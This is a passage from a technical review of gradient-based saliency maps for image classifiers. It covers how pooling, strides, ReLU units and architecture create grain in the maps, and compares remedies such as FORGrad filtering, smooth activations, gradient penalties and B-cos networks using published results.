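Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured how much fine detail each layer adds to the gradient. They used a Fourier transform, which splits a map into waves of different frequencies, from broad patches to patterns that alternate from one pixel to the next. They averaged the strength of these waves over all directions and over 1,000 images, and called the resulting curve of strength against frequency a Fourier signature. They summarised the curve by its slope. A steeply negative slope means little fine detail, and a slope near zero means a lot.

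In a ResNet50, the slope jumped towards zero at each max-pooling step between blocks and stayed roughly level within each block. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar pattern, so here too the architecture shapes the map before any training. When Muzellec and colleagues used average pooling instead, the gradients had clearly less high-frequency content, though some remained at the highest frequencies.

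The ResNet50 experiment doesn't isolate max pooling, because average pooling also replaced the strided convolutions. VGG16 is a better test, since it shrinks images only by max pooling. There, too, high-frequency content rose sharply at each max-pooling layer, with or without training. The trained network's other layers seemed to smooth the gradient again. With average pooling, the gradient had less fine detail after each pooling layer than after the convolutions. Max pooling with a stride of 1 added less fine detail than with a stride of 2, but increasing the stride from 2 to 4 made little difference.

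Together, these results are strong evidence that downsampling causes much of the fine grain in these networks' gradients, though *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) attributes some of it to the ReLU function itself.

Vision transformers can also produce grids, although they have no max pooling. A standard vision transformer first cuts the image into patches, often 16 pixels wide, and multiplies each patch by the same weights. This is a convolution whose stride equals the patch width. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, attribute the grids in transformer maps to this step and to attention, the mechanism by which patches exchange information. Part of their method is to rotate the image slightly, compute a map, rotate the map back and average the results over 50 random versions. The object lines up across the versions but the grid doesn't,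 so averaging suppresses the grid.

### Filtering the gradient with FORGrad

Muzellec and colleagues' method, FORGrad, removes the high frequencies from the gradient of an existing network. It takes the gradient's Fourier transform, discards every frequency above a cut-off σ, and transforms the rest back into pixels. An explanation method such as SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients then uses the filtered gradient in place of the original. The cut-off is

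σ* = the σ that maximises the average of (insertion score − deletion score)

over 1,280 ImageNet images, with a separate search for each network and explanation method. Muzellec and colleagues call this difference faithfulness. It is one particular measure of faithfulness in the wider sense, and it inherits the problems of both scores. The table shows its value before and after filtering, on a different set of 1,280 images.

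| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 → 0.28 | −0.01 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.10 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 → 0.26 | 0.05 → 0.06 | 0.16 → 0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.11 → 0.07 | 0.19 → 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.02 → 0.05 | 0.11 → 0.17 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 → 0.35 | −0.02 → 0.06 | 0.05 → 0.10 |

Filtering helped most on ResNet50, where filtered SmoothGrad came close to the score of 0.41 for RISE, a method that covers random parts of the image and uses no gradients. RISE took 626 seconds for 100 images, while the filtered plain gradient took 0.89 seconds. Filtering mostly helped less on ViT, a vision transformer. Muzellec and colleagues attribute this to ViT's lack of pooling and strides, although its patches also act as a stride. They describe the improvement from filtering as consistent, but the score for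 Integrated Gradients fell on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that shrinks images with strided convolutions.

The filter removes much more than a pixel-level grid. In one of the paper's examples, the best cut-off for gradient times input was 10 cycles per image. Across a 224-pixel image, a two-pixel grid has 112 cycles and a 16-pixel grid has 14, so this cut-off removes both, along with most edges and textures. Some of the gain may come from turning scattered pixels into compact patches, which raises insertion scores. *Feature Visualization* had warned that suppressing high frequencies also suppresses legitimate features such as edges. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025) criticises FORGrad for using the same cut-off for every image.

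Muzellec and colleagues reported insertion and deletion scores separately for a version of the test that fills the gaps with random noise. In that version, filtering improved most insertion scores but worsened most deletion scores. The plain gradient's insertion score rose from 0.27 to 0.37, but its deletion score also rose, from 0.08 to 0.09, which is slightly worse. Across seven gradient methods, insertion improved for six, while deletion worsened for five and improved for one.

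A control experiment by Muzellec and colleagues suggests one reason. They scored maps unrelated to the network or the image, either a single random blob or the same blob's pixels scattered at random.

| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.127 | 0.316 |
| Random blob | 0.205 | 0.187 |
| Random scattered pixels | 0.138 | 0.179 |

The scattered pixels did almost as well on deletion as the real gradient, presumably because scattered gaps damage the whole image at once. Smoothing a map removes this advantage, so a slightly worse deletion score after filtering doesn't necessarily mean the map is less faithful.

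An independent test found smaller gains. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026), FORGrad raised the difference between insertion and deletion scores on a ResNet50 from 0.294 to 0.308 for the plain gradient and from 0.374 to 0.407 for Integrated Gradients. These gains are uncertain because the unfiltered scores are identical to the four-network averages reported elsewhere in the paper, so the comparison may mix results from different networks.

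### Replacing the strided layers

*Smooth Deep Saliency* tries to remove the grid at its source. Herdt and colleagues wanted maps from a network's hidden layers, because maps at the input are noisy and maps at the last convolutional layer are coarse. Strided convolutions deeper in the network put strong grids in these hidden maps. The paper compares three remedies:

- **Bilinear surrogate.** A new path replaces each strided convolution except the first. It has two convolutions with a stride of 1, and between them a step that shrinks the map by interpolating between neighbouring values. Training teaches each path to reproduce the output of the layer it replaces, while the rest of the network stays fixed.
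- **Backward hook.** The network's predictions stay the same, but the backward pass averages four copies of each strided layer's gradient, shifted by zero or one position in each direction. In the 4 by 4 example, every pixel would get (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5.
- **Forward hook.** Each strided layer runs on four shifted copies of its input and averages the results, so the averaged gradient follows from ordinary backpropagation.

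With the surrogate, ImageNet accuracy fell only slightly, from 76.15% to 76.05% for ResNet50 and from 73.29% to 73.12% for ResNet34. The forward hook lowered it to 73.00% for ResNet50 and 53.25% for ResNet34. Herdt and colleagues measured smoothness by total variation, the amount by which neighbouring values in a map differ. The table shows the average change for maps made with DeepLIFT, a method that measures contributions relative to a baseline image. The smoothness figures also include a network trained to detect tumours, while the other columns cover only hidden layers of the three ImageNet networks.

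| Remedy | Total variation | Insertion score | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear surrogate | −10.5% | +2.14% | +11.8% |
| Backward hook | −13.9% | +0.84% | +16.2% |
| Forward hook | −17.2% | −7.02% | +44.2% |

Every remedy made the maps smoother but worsened the deletion scores, most of all for the smoothest maps. Herdt and colleagues suggest that the original network may rely on fewer pixels because its strided layers give some positions more weight, while the surrogate relies on pixels more evenly. If so, the two networks differ in how much they rely on each pixel, which is what a map is supposed to show, even though they are almost equally accurate.

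This explanation can't account for the backward hook's worse deletion score, because the hook doesn't change the network's predictions. Its smoother maps may miss pixels that matter more to the original network. Or the deletion score may simply favour scattered maps, as in Muzellec and colleagues' control. Shifting the grid in the original map by one position would test this, because the map would stay scattered but mark the wrong places. If the deletion score stayed the same, it would not depend on the grid's exact position.

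The smoother maps can still be useful. For a network that outlines tumours in tissue scans, the input map showed mainly edges and noise, and the map from the last layer of the network's encoder highlighted the whole tumour, which the prediction already showed. A map from an early hidden layer of the surrogate highlighted individual cell nuclei. A pathologist could check whether those cells are sensible ones for the network to use, but the check applies to the original network only if the surrogate uses the same cells.

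### What a cleaner map can hide

These methods change different things, so their maps support different conclusions. Replacing layers produces a new network, whose exact gradient is the map. The map explains the original network only to the extent that the two networks work alike, and similar accuracy is weak evidence that they do.

Changing only the backward pass keeps the original predictions, but the resulting map is no longer their gradient, and much of its clarity may come from the correction. Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, rescales the backward signal of a fixed network at several points and trains the scales so that the final picture reproduces the input image. On ImageNet with a ResNet50, this raised the structural similarity between picture and image from 0.048 to 0.417. Because the scales were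 trained to produce this resemblance, it is weak evidence about which parts of the image determine the class.

Filtering changes neither the network nor its backward pass, and we know exactly which frequencies it removes. But the result depends on whether we filter before or after taking absolute values. If the gradients in a tile are 1, −1, −1 and 1, averaging them gives 0, while averaging their absolute values gives 1. Filtering the finished map, after absolute values have been taken, can therefore turn a rapidly alternating pattern into a solid patch of apparent importance. On ResNet50, Muzellec and colleagues got a faithfulness score of 0.37 for SmoothGrad when they filtered the gradients, and 0.32 when they filtered the finished map.

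They also argue that the high frequencies carry little information, because their filtered gradients predicted the effect of small changes to the image almost as well as the originals. But this result depends on which changes we try. In the 4 by 4 example, where the gradient in each tile is 1, 1, 1 and −1, a strong filter leaves 0.5 at every pixel. If we brighten the whole image by 0.01, both gradients correctly predict that the score rises by 0.08. If we brighten only the bottom-right pixel of each tile by 0.01, the score falls by 0.04, but the filtered gradient predicts a rise of 0.02.

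The grid is an artefact of the architecture, but it correctly describes how the network responds to small changes. Odena and colleagues made the same point about strided layers, which can make a network far more sensitive to some pixels than to their neighbours for no good reason. They speculated that this might make adversarial attacks easier but did not test it. Wróbel and colleagues likewise accept that the grids in transformers contribute to the model's behaviour, but remove them because they vary too little between images to explain a particular prediction. That is reasonable for finding out which object a classifier responded to, but checking how easily small changes could fool the classifier requires the unfiltered gradient.

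## How activation functions, depth and skip connections change the gradient

Downsampling causes only part of the graininess in a gradient map. ReLU units may also contribute, because the gradient changes abruptly whenever one switches on or off, and a deep network contains many of them. Skip connections, normalisation layers and smoother activation functions alter this effect.

### Shattered gradients

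In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) first studied networks that map one number to another, with 200 ReLU units per layer and random, untrained weights. They computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually across the inputs, because each unit that switched on added only its own small weight. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated, an effect they call shattering.

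We can count paths to work out how quickly the correlation between the gradients at two inputs falls with depth. Each gradient is a sum over the paths through the network along which every unit is on. Since the weights are random, the two gradients are correlated only through paths that are active for both inputs. Suppose each layer has N units and weights with a variance of 2/N, a standard choice for ReLU networks. If half the units are on for any one input, each layer multiplies the gradient's variance by N × ½ × 2/N = 1. If a quarter are on for both inputs, as expected when units turn on independently for each input, each layer multiplies the covariance by N × ¼ × 2/N = ½, so the correlation halves with every layer.

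A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output. This direct route is open for every input, so it adds 1 to both factors, making them 2 and 3/2. The correlation then falls by only a quarter per layer. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's signals to mean zero and variance one across a batch of images. Combining it with skip connections slows the decline much further.

| Network | Correlation after L layers | After 100 layers |
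|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1/2ᴸ | about 10⁻³⁰ |
| Skip connections | (3/4)ᴸ | about 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Skip connections and batch normalisation | roughly 1/(c√L) | 0.1 if c = 1, 0.7 if c = 0.1 |

Here c scales each layer's contribution before the skip connection adds it to the rest. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016) explains the benefit of skip connections in a similar way. It treats such a network as a collection of paths of different lengths and finds that only the short paths contribute gradient during training.

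These rates apply to pairs of inputs that share no more active units than expected by chance, but two nearly identical photographs share more. If 45% of the units in each layer are on for both, the same calculation shows that the correlation in a plain network falls by 10% per layer, which still leaves only 0.005 after 50 layers.

Balduzzi and colleagues also compared the gradients of convolutional networks at 256 CIFAR-10 photographs. In two-layer networks, the gradients fell into visible groups. At 50 layers, the groups disappeared in plain networks but remained in networks of equivalent size with skip connections. The comparison isolates the architecture well, but the theory covers only untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training.

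They then tested whether shattering makes deep networks hard to train. They paired each unit with one of opposite sign, so that

W·ReLU(x) − W·ReLU(−x) = Wx

and the whole network starts out linear. On CIFAR-10, these networks trained about as well as networks with skip connections, even with nearly 200 layers, while ordinary plain networks got steadily worse with depth. This is good evidence that shattering interferes with training, but the experiment didn't examine saliency maps.

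*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of explanation methods, applies the shattering result to saliency maps and concludes that the noise in the gradients carries over to the maps. Shattering can explain why the maps of two similar images differ so much, but it doesn't by itself explain the grain within one map. A linear classifier with random weights has the same gradient at every image, so there is no shattering, yet its map still looks like random noise.

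### Expected frequency

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues measured the grain within a map in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025). Their measure, expected frequency, is

EF = ∫ ω S(ω) dω

where S(ω) is the share of the map's power at the spatial frequency ω. If half the power is at 10 cycles per image and half at 100, the expected frequency is 55. To keep a few large values from dominating the result, they first replaced each value in the map with its rank among the pixels.

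Their theory connects this grain with sharp changes in the function that the network computes. Part of the connection follows from calculus. The slope of sin(ωx) is ω cos(ωx), so doubling ω doubles the maximum slope. *Gradient Residual Connections* (2026) restates a more general theorem that a function's squared gradient over a small region depends on its average squared frequency there. But this concerns only the size of the gradient, not how its values are arranged across the image.

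To get from the function to the map, Mehrpanah and colleagues approximate a trained network by

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ)

where the xᵢ are training images and the kernel k measures how similar two images are. For ReLU networks the kernel resembles e^(−|d|), where d is the difference between the images, and has a sharp peak at d = 0. Suppose that along a row of pixels an image goes from slightly darker than a training image to slightly brighter, with differences of −0.02, −0.01, 0.01 and 0.02. The slopes of this kernel are 0.98, 0.99, −0.99 and −0.98, so the map has an abrupt edge where the two images cross. A smooth kernel, e^(−d²), has slopes of 0.04, 0.02, −0.02 and −0.04, which change gradually.

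The proof depends on strong simplifications. It uses a single training image and applies the kernel to each pixel separately. If the kernel depended on the overall distance between two images, its gradient would be proportional to the difference between them and would not jump where their pixel values cross. The proof also assumes that brightness varies gradually across the image, which the paper acknowledges rules out edges. Support for the theory therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

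### Training with a smoother ReLU

To make a network's function less sharp, Mehrpanah and colleagues smoothed the ReLU by convolving it with a Gaussian, which averages the function over a small neighbourhood of each point. In practice they used a close approximation called Softplus:

Softplus(x) = (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βx)), with slope 1/(1 + e^(−βx))

Softplus bends gradually when β is small and approaches the ReLU as β grows. In the two-pixel network from the first section, with the first pixel fixed at 0.6, the ReLU network's gradient jumps from (2, −2) to (3, −1) as the second pixel rises from 0.39 to 0.41. With Softplus units and β = 10, the gradient only moves from (2.26, −1.31) to (2.26, −1.21).

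The experiments used small convolutional networks trained on Fashion MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The networks had three to five layers and no skip connections or batch normalisation. Within each dataset, β was the only architecture or training setting that varied. Across ten training runs per setting, expected frequency rose with β on all three datasets. On Imagenette, it was 0.390 for the ReLU network and 0.202 for the network with β = 0.9, in the paper's units.

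This is the most direct evidence that the activation function affects grain, but it comes from networks of limited accuracy. Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training at a validation accuracy of 80% on Fashion MNIST, 70% on CIFAR-10 and 60% on Imagenette, so that the networks would be equally accurate. When they removed the cap on Imagenette and trained for about 200 passes through the data, the smoother networks were less accurate. Lower values of β still gave less grain, but the pattern was less clear.

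Smoothness alone may not explain the lost accuracy. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) points out that Softplus maps zero to a positive number, and that this offset grows with depth. Applying Softplus five times to zero gives about 2 when β = 0.9. The paper uses a centred version to avoid this.

Training can also undo the smoothing. Multiplying a unit's input by 10 sharpens the unit's response as much as multiplying β by 10, so a network with large weights can change abruptly even if its activation function is smooth. The guarantee in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that a smaller β makes gradient maps more stable therefore holds only when the networks being compared have equally large weights.

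The results were different for vision transformers (ViTs). On ImageNet, a pretrained ViT had an expected frequency of 0.222, compared with 0.263 for a ResNet50, but the two networks differ in much more than their activation functions. Mehrpanah and colleagues therefore trained two ViTs from scratch on Imagenette, one with ReLU and one with GELU, a smooth function common in transformers. The GELU network had a slightly higher expected frequency, 0.248 against 0.239, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Mehrpanah and colleagues suggest that transformers may not fit the kernel assumed in the proof.

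In an appendix, Mehrpanah and colleagues changed other parts of the convolutional networks. Skip connections slightly increased the high-frequency content of the maps, batch normalisation increased it considerably, and depth made little difference. In every case, ReLU produced grainier maps than its smoothed version.

They note that the result for skip connections needs to be reconciled with the work on shattered gradients. But Balduzzi and colleagues compared gradients at different inputs in mostly untrained networks, while Mehrpanah and colleagues measured grain within the gradient maps of trained ones. The random linear classifier shows that a network can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

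Balduzzi and colleagues found that units deep in their plain networks without batch normalisation were either always on or always off, and so behaved almost linearly. With batch normalisation, most units were on for about half the inputs. This may help explain the effect of batch normalisation, because the gradient can jump in more places when more units switch on and off.

### The explanation gap

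Methods such as SmoothGrad also produce smoother maps, but they leave the trained network as it is. Mehrpanah and colleagues describe the result as the gradient of a surrogate, a different function f̃ that usually exists only implicitly. They define the explanation gap as

G = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx

over the data. The plain gradient has no gap, because f̃ = f. For other methods the surrogate is hard to obtain, so they use the change in expected frequency as a substitute. The table shows their results on Imagenette.

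| Map | ReLU: EF | ReLU: change | Smoothed: EF | Smoothed: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0.000 | 0.202 | 0.000 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

The plain gradient of the smoothed network is less grainy than any of the ReLU network's maps, and it is an exact gradient of the network that makes the predictions. SmoothGrad changes it very little because it has little grain to remove.

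The substitute can show that a map differs from the gradient, but not that the two agree. For example, the measured change is zero for a gradient map flipped left to right. The small change for Integrated Gradients therefore doesn't mean that its maps are faithful to the gradient.

Training a smoother network also helps only if that network is the one being used. If a hospital has deployed a ReLU classifier, the gradient of a separately trained Softplus classifier explains a different model, just as a surrogate does. The hospital could deploy the Softplus classifier instead, so that the gradient explains the model in use, but that classifier may be less accurate.

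Replacing the activation function after training falls between these options. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* uses Softplus only while computing the explanation, and proves a relation between this and SmoothGrad for a network with one layer. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) makes the same replacement to get second derivatives, and justifies it with a proof that outputs and attributions barely change. The proof is reassuring when Softplus's parameter β is large, but Softplus then stays close to the ReLU and does little smoothing. Lowering β smooths the map more because it changes the function more.

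### Is the grain noise or real sensitivity?

Muzellec and colleagues filtered high frequencies out of the gradient and regard them as artefacts. Mehrpanah and colleagues think these frequencies are a sign that the network relies on fine detail, and that filtering them out would hide this reliance.

As with the grids from pooling and strides, each side can be partly right, and a simple function shows why. Suppose small changes a and b to two pixels alter the score by

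sin(a) + 0.1 sin(50b)

The gradient is 1 for the first pixel and 5 for the second, so the map marks the second as more important. That ranking is correct if each pixel increases by 0.01, since the score rises by 0.01 for the first and 0.05 for the second. It is misleading for an increase of 0.5, because the first pixel then raises the score by 0.48, while no change to the second can move the score by more than 0.1.

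Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does, reverses the ranking. With a noise standard deviation of 0.05, the averaged gradient is still about 1 for the first pixel but only 0.22 for the second. An earlier paper from the same group, *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025), proves more generally that differentiation amplifies high frequencies and added noise suppresses them, so a pixel can look important at one noise level and unimportant at another.

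Anyone who filters a gradient should therefore report the cut-off, because the discarded part can matter a great deal for adversarial attacks. If 80% of a gradient's squared length lies above the cut-off, an attack along the filtered gradient will, to a first approximation, raise the score 45% as much as an attack of the same length along the full gradient.

In Muzellec and colleagues' test with small changes, filtered gradients also predicted the score far better than a gradient of zeros or one with its pixels shuffled. These controls show that the low frequencies carry information, but they don't rule out that the high frequencies do too. However, "reliance" is too strong a word for what expected frequency measures, because a network may respond to fine patterns that hardly ever occur in photographs. To show that it relies on fine detail, we would have to remove that detail from the images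 and see whether accuracy falls.

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, proposed that noise also comes from irrelevant features that pass through ReLU units. Their remedy blocks weak contributions during the backward pass. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) instead softens the ReLU's on-off switch during that pass. Both methods change only the backward pass, so neither makes the network itself less sensitive.

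A smoother network's gradient better predicts how its output changes over larger distances in the input. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) replaced both ReLU and max pooling with smooth versions and found that this lowered the explanations' infidelity, a measure of how badly a map predicts the effect of changing the input.

### Penalising large gradients in different architectures

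If the grain reflects real sensitivity, training should be able to reduce both together. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did this by training a Swin Transformer with the gradient penalty described earlier. Against small attacks, which changed each pixel value by at most 1/255, its accuracy was 72.04%, compared with 72.46% for adversarial training. Training with the penalty took 63% as much time per batch as adversarial training because it doesn't require a search for an attack on each image.

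Earlier researchers had found such penalties much less effective on large datasets. To test whether ReLU was responsible, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took a pretrained ResNet-50 and replaced its ReLUs with one of two smooth functions, GELU or SiLU. They briefly retrained each version to recover its accuracy, and did the same with an unchanged ReLU version. They then trained all three with the same recipe, keeping the batch normalisation statistics fixed.

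| Training | Activation | Unaltered images | Attacks of 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% |
| Gradient penalty | GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% |
| Gradient penalty | SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| Adversarial | GELU | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| Adversarial | SiLU | 60.58% | 33.40% |

These results are strong evidence about architecture because only the activation function varied within each kind of training. A smooth activation raised accuracy under attack by about 23 points with the gradient penalty, but by only one or two points with adversarial training. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) had already reported that replacing ReLU helps adversarial training without lowering ordinary accuracy.

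The two-pixel network shows why the penalty needs smooth units. At (0.6, 0.3) the second unit is off, so it contributes nothing to the gradient or to the penalty. The penalty therefore can't adjust the unit's weights, even though a slightly brighter pixel would switch it on and change the gradient. A Softplus unit with β = 10 would pass on 27% of the gradient at that point, so the penalty could adjust its weights. The choice of activation may not be the only reason earlier attempts failed. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also found that training could collapse without a low initial learning rate and an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each weight.

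After training with the penalty, the Swin Transformer reached 51.58% accuracy under attack, much higher than the ResNet-50. This comparison doesn't isolate the architecture, since the Swin also started from a more accurate pretrained network and trained for twice as long. Adversarial training improved by a similar proportion, so the penalty achieved about 92% of its robustness in both the Swin and the smooth ResNets. The modern architecture and longer training evidently helped both methods, while the smooth activation made the penalty competitive.

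The two methods also produced similar functions near the original images. Curvature, measured as the largest second derivative of the loss divided by the size of its gradient, averaged around 10,000 for the ordinary Swin and about 2 for both robust versions. Farther from the images in the direction of an attack, curvature grew faster in the network trained with the penalty. This is consistent with that network's slightly lower robustness, since the penalty applies only at the unaltered images.

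A smooth activation did not produce readable gradients without such training. The ordinary Swin had smooth activations, but its loss gradients looked like noise and were larger on average than those of an ordinary ReLU ResNet-50.

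## Networks designed so that their explanations are readable

Some researchers design networks that can be explained without a separate interpretation method. In B-cos networks, the computation for each image reduces to a single matrix that multiplies the pixels, and training pushes the rows of that matrix to resemble the classes. FA-CNN (2026) reserves a group of feature maps for each class. Both approaches give explanations that add up exactly to the class score, although this is a weaker guarantee than it seems.

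### The dynamic linear map

A ReLU multiplies its input by a gate of one or zero. For a given image, a layer without constant terms is therefore just a matrix, namely its weights with the rows of the switched-off units set to zero. Multiplying the matrices of all the layers gives

f(x) = W_L(x) ⋯ W₂(x) W₁(x) x = W(x)x

The network's dynamic linear map, W(x), has one row for each class. If we multiply each entry in a class's row by the value of its pixel, we get the pixels' contributions to that class's logit, which sum exactly to the logit.

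Suppose we drop the constant from the two-pixel network, so that S = 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂). At (0.6, 0.5) both units are on and the row is (3, −1). The pixels' contributions are 1.8 and −0.5, which sum to the logit, 1.3. With the original constant of −1, the row and the contributions are the same but the logit is 0.3. The −1 is not part of any pixel's contribution, so the summary is exact only for networks without constants.

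The row equals the gradient if W(x) stays the same under small changes to the image. By the product rule,

∂f/∂xⱼ = Wⱼ(x) + Σᵢ xᵢ ∂Wᵢ(x)/∂xⱼ

In a ReLU network the gates are constant within each region of pixel space, so the second term is zero. Max pooling behaves the same way, with a gate of one for the largest value and zero for the others. The contributions then equal the gradient times the input. An ordinary ReLU network without constants therefore has an exact linear summary, but it usually looks noisy when shown as an image.

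The row of W(x) and the input gradient differ when gates vary smoothly. The activation function GELU multiplies its input z by Φ(z), the cumulative normal distribution. At z = 1 the gate is 0.84 but the slope is 1.08, because the gate itself grows with z. Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, use the gate in their explanations. Attention also fits the form W(x)x, since each patch receives a weighted sum of the others. Computing the row then means holding those weights fixed, although they depend on the image.

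### Rewarding alignment

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, made the row readable by changing what each unit computes. An ordinary unit computes w · x, which equals ‖w‖‖x‖ cos(x, w). A B-cos unit scales its weights to length one, written ŵ, and computes

B-cos(x; w) = (ŵ · x) · |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

With B = 1 this is an ordinary weighted sum. A larger B reduces the output when the weights and the input point in different directions.

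For B = 2, weights (1, 0) and input (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, the dot product is 0.3 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is their product, 0.18. If the weights were (0.6, 0.8), which point in the same direction as the input, the output would be 0.5. A unit's output can't exceed the length of its input, and equals it only when the weights and input are perfectly aligned.

Training uses a separate yes-or-no loss for each class, which rewards a high logit for the correct class. Because every layer's output is bounded, the network can produce its highest logits only if units throughout it align with their inputs. The unit is non-linear when B is above 1, so the network doesn't need ReLUs. In a two-dimensional example, the best weights of an ordinary linear classifier depended on where both classes lay, but with a large B the best weights pointed at the cluster of their own class wherever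 the other class was.

Software computes the map in one backward pass that treats the cosine factors as constants. Each pixel has six channels, (r, g, b, 1 − r, 1 − g, 1 − b), so that black pixels can also contribute to the logit. The software converts the row's weights back into colours, shows only pixels whose total contribution is positive and makes those with small weights transparent. Weights that align with a photograph have colours similar to it, so some of the resemblance follows from the design.

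Small networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different values of B provide the clearest evidence that alignment makes the maps readable. As B rose from 1 to 2.5, the maps looked more like the objects and located them better. Accuracy peaked at 93.8% for B = 1.25 and fell to 92.4% for B = 2.5.

### Accuracy and the grid pointing game

On ImageNet, the first B-cos networks ranged from 1.9 points less accurate to 0.6 points more accurate than their ordinary counterparts. With longer training, a B-cos DenseNet-121 matched the ordinary version's accuracy of 74.4%. But these networks computed two B-cos outputs for every unit and kept the larger, which gave the DenseNet about twice as many parameters. With one output per unit and roughly the original size, it reached 72.6%. Training and inference also took up to 60% longer.

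Böhle and colleagues tested the maps with the grid pointing game, which they had introduced in earlier work. It combines images of different classes into one large image, usually a 3 by 3 grid, and makes a map for each class present. The score for a class is

positive contributions inside its own cell / positive contributions in the whole grid

A map that spread its contributions evenly would score 11% on a 3 by 3 grid and 25% on a 2 by 2 grid. The test used 500 grids, built from images the network classified correctly with high confidence.

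*B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with more architectures, mostly without doubling the units. The table shows ImageNet accuracy, with the difference from the ordinary network in brackets, and scores on 3 by 3 grids.

| Network | B-cos accuracy | Built-in map | Integrated Gradients, B-cos network | Integrated Gradients, ordinary network |
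|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 69.0% (−1.4) | 85.6% | 59.2% | 21.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% (−0.2) | 90.2% | 57.5% | 26.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 73.6% (−0.8) | 92.1% | 50.9% | 23.0% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 75.6% (−2.0) | 91.2% | 63.0% | 27.1% |

The last two columns use the same explanation method, so the difference between them comes from the networks. B-cos networks are evidently easier to explain, even with a method designed for other networks. The built-in map adds another 26 to 41 points. Grad-CAM also did well, though its maps are much coarser.

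The game has a known answer only if all the evidence for a class is in that class's cell. If a patch of fur in the cat's cell raises the "dog" logit, a faithful map loses points for showing it. The score also doesn't measure which pixels matter within a cell, so a map that filled only the correct cell with random positive values would get 100%.

### Constants that the network learned to imitate

The 2023 networks restored normalisation layers, which make deep networks easier to train but usually add constants. In small CIFAR-10 networks with batch normalisation, these constants accounted for most of the difference between the two highest logits. Böhle and colleagues therefore removed the learned constants, as well as the stored average that batch normalisation normally subtracts.

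In some networks, the image borders, which are present in every photograph, added a large positive amount to all the logits, and the object lowered the logits of the wrong classes. The maps correctly showed this, with bright borders and little of the object. Subtracting the average map over all classes made the object visible because it removed the borders' contribution, which was common to every class.

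Böhle and colleagues fixed the problem by changing the training target for wrong classes from 0 to 1/C, where C is the number of classes. The target logit for a wrong class is then about zero instead of strongly negative. With this change, the maps focused on the objects. Other traces of the architecture remained, such as grid patterns in B-cos ResNets, which Böhle and colleagues attribute to downsampling.

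### Transformers and pretrained networks

Böhle and colleagues also built B-cos vision transformers. They left most of the attention mechanism unchanged and replaced most other weighted sums with B-cos units. The smallest model lost 10.3 points of accuracy, while the base-sized model lost 0.9 points and reached 74.4%. On 2 by 2 grids, the base model's built-in map scored 74.6%, or 86.5% if four convolutional layers processed the image first. The sums are not quite complete for transformers because these models add a learned constant to each patch to mark its position.

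Training every B-cos network from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Arya and colleagues convert existing networks. An ordinary layer is a B-cos layer with B = 1, except that its weight vectors aren't scaled to unit length. To convert a network, they keep the trained weights and activation functions, adapt the first layer to six colour channels, set B to 2, remove the bias terms and fine-tune the network on the original task.

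This recipe works less well for transformers. Maser, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *Align Once to Explain*, proposed a different way to train the converted network, called ALOE. They use the original network as a teacher and train the B-cos copy to reproduce its internal features on unlabelled photographs, with the loss

1 − cos(copy's features, teacher's features)

applied to the final representation of the image and to each patch at three depths. One of their teachers was SigLIP2, a network trained to match images with text. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for its base-sized version. The first column of figures comes from a linear classifier trained on the fixed features. The second comes from choosing the class whose written description best matches the image, without any further training.

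| Image encoder | Linear classifier | Matching descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Original SigLIP2 | 84.20% | 78.07% |
| Converted by fine-tuning | 75.05% | 61.01% |
| Aligned with ALOE | 83.80% | 77.20% |

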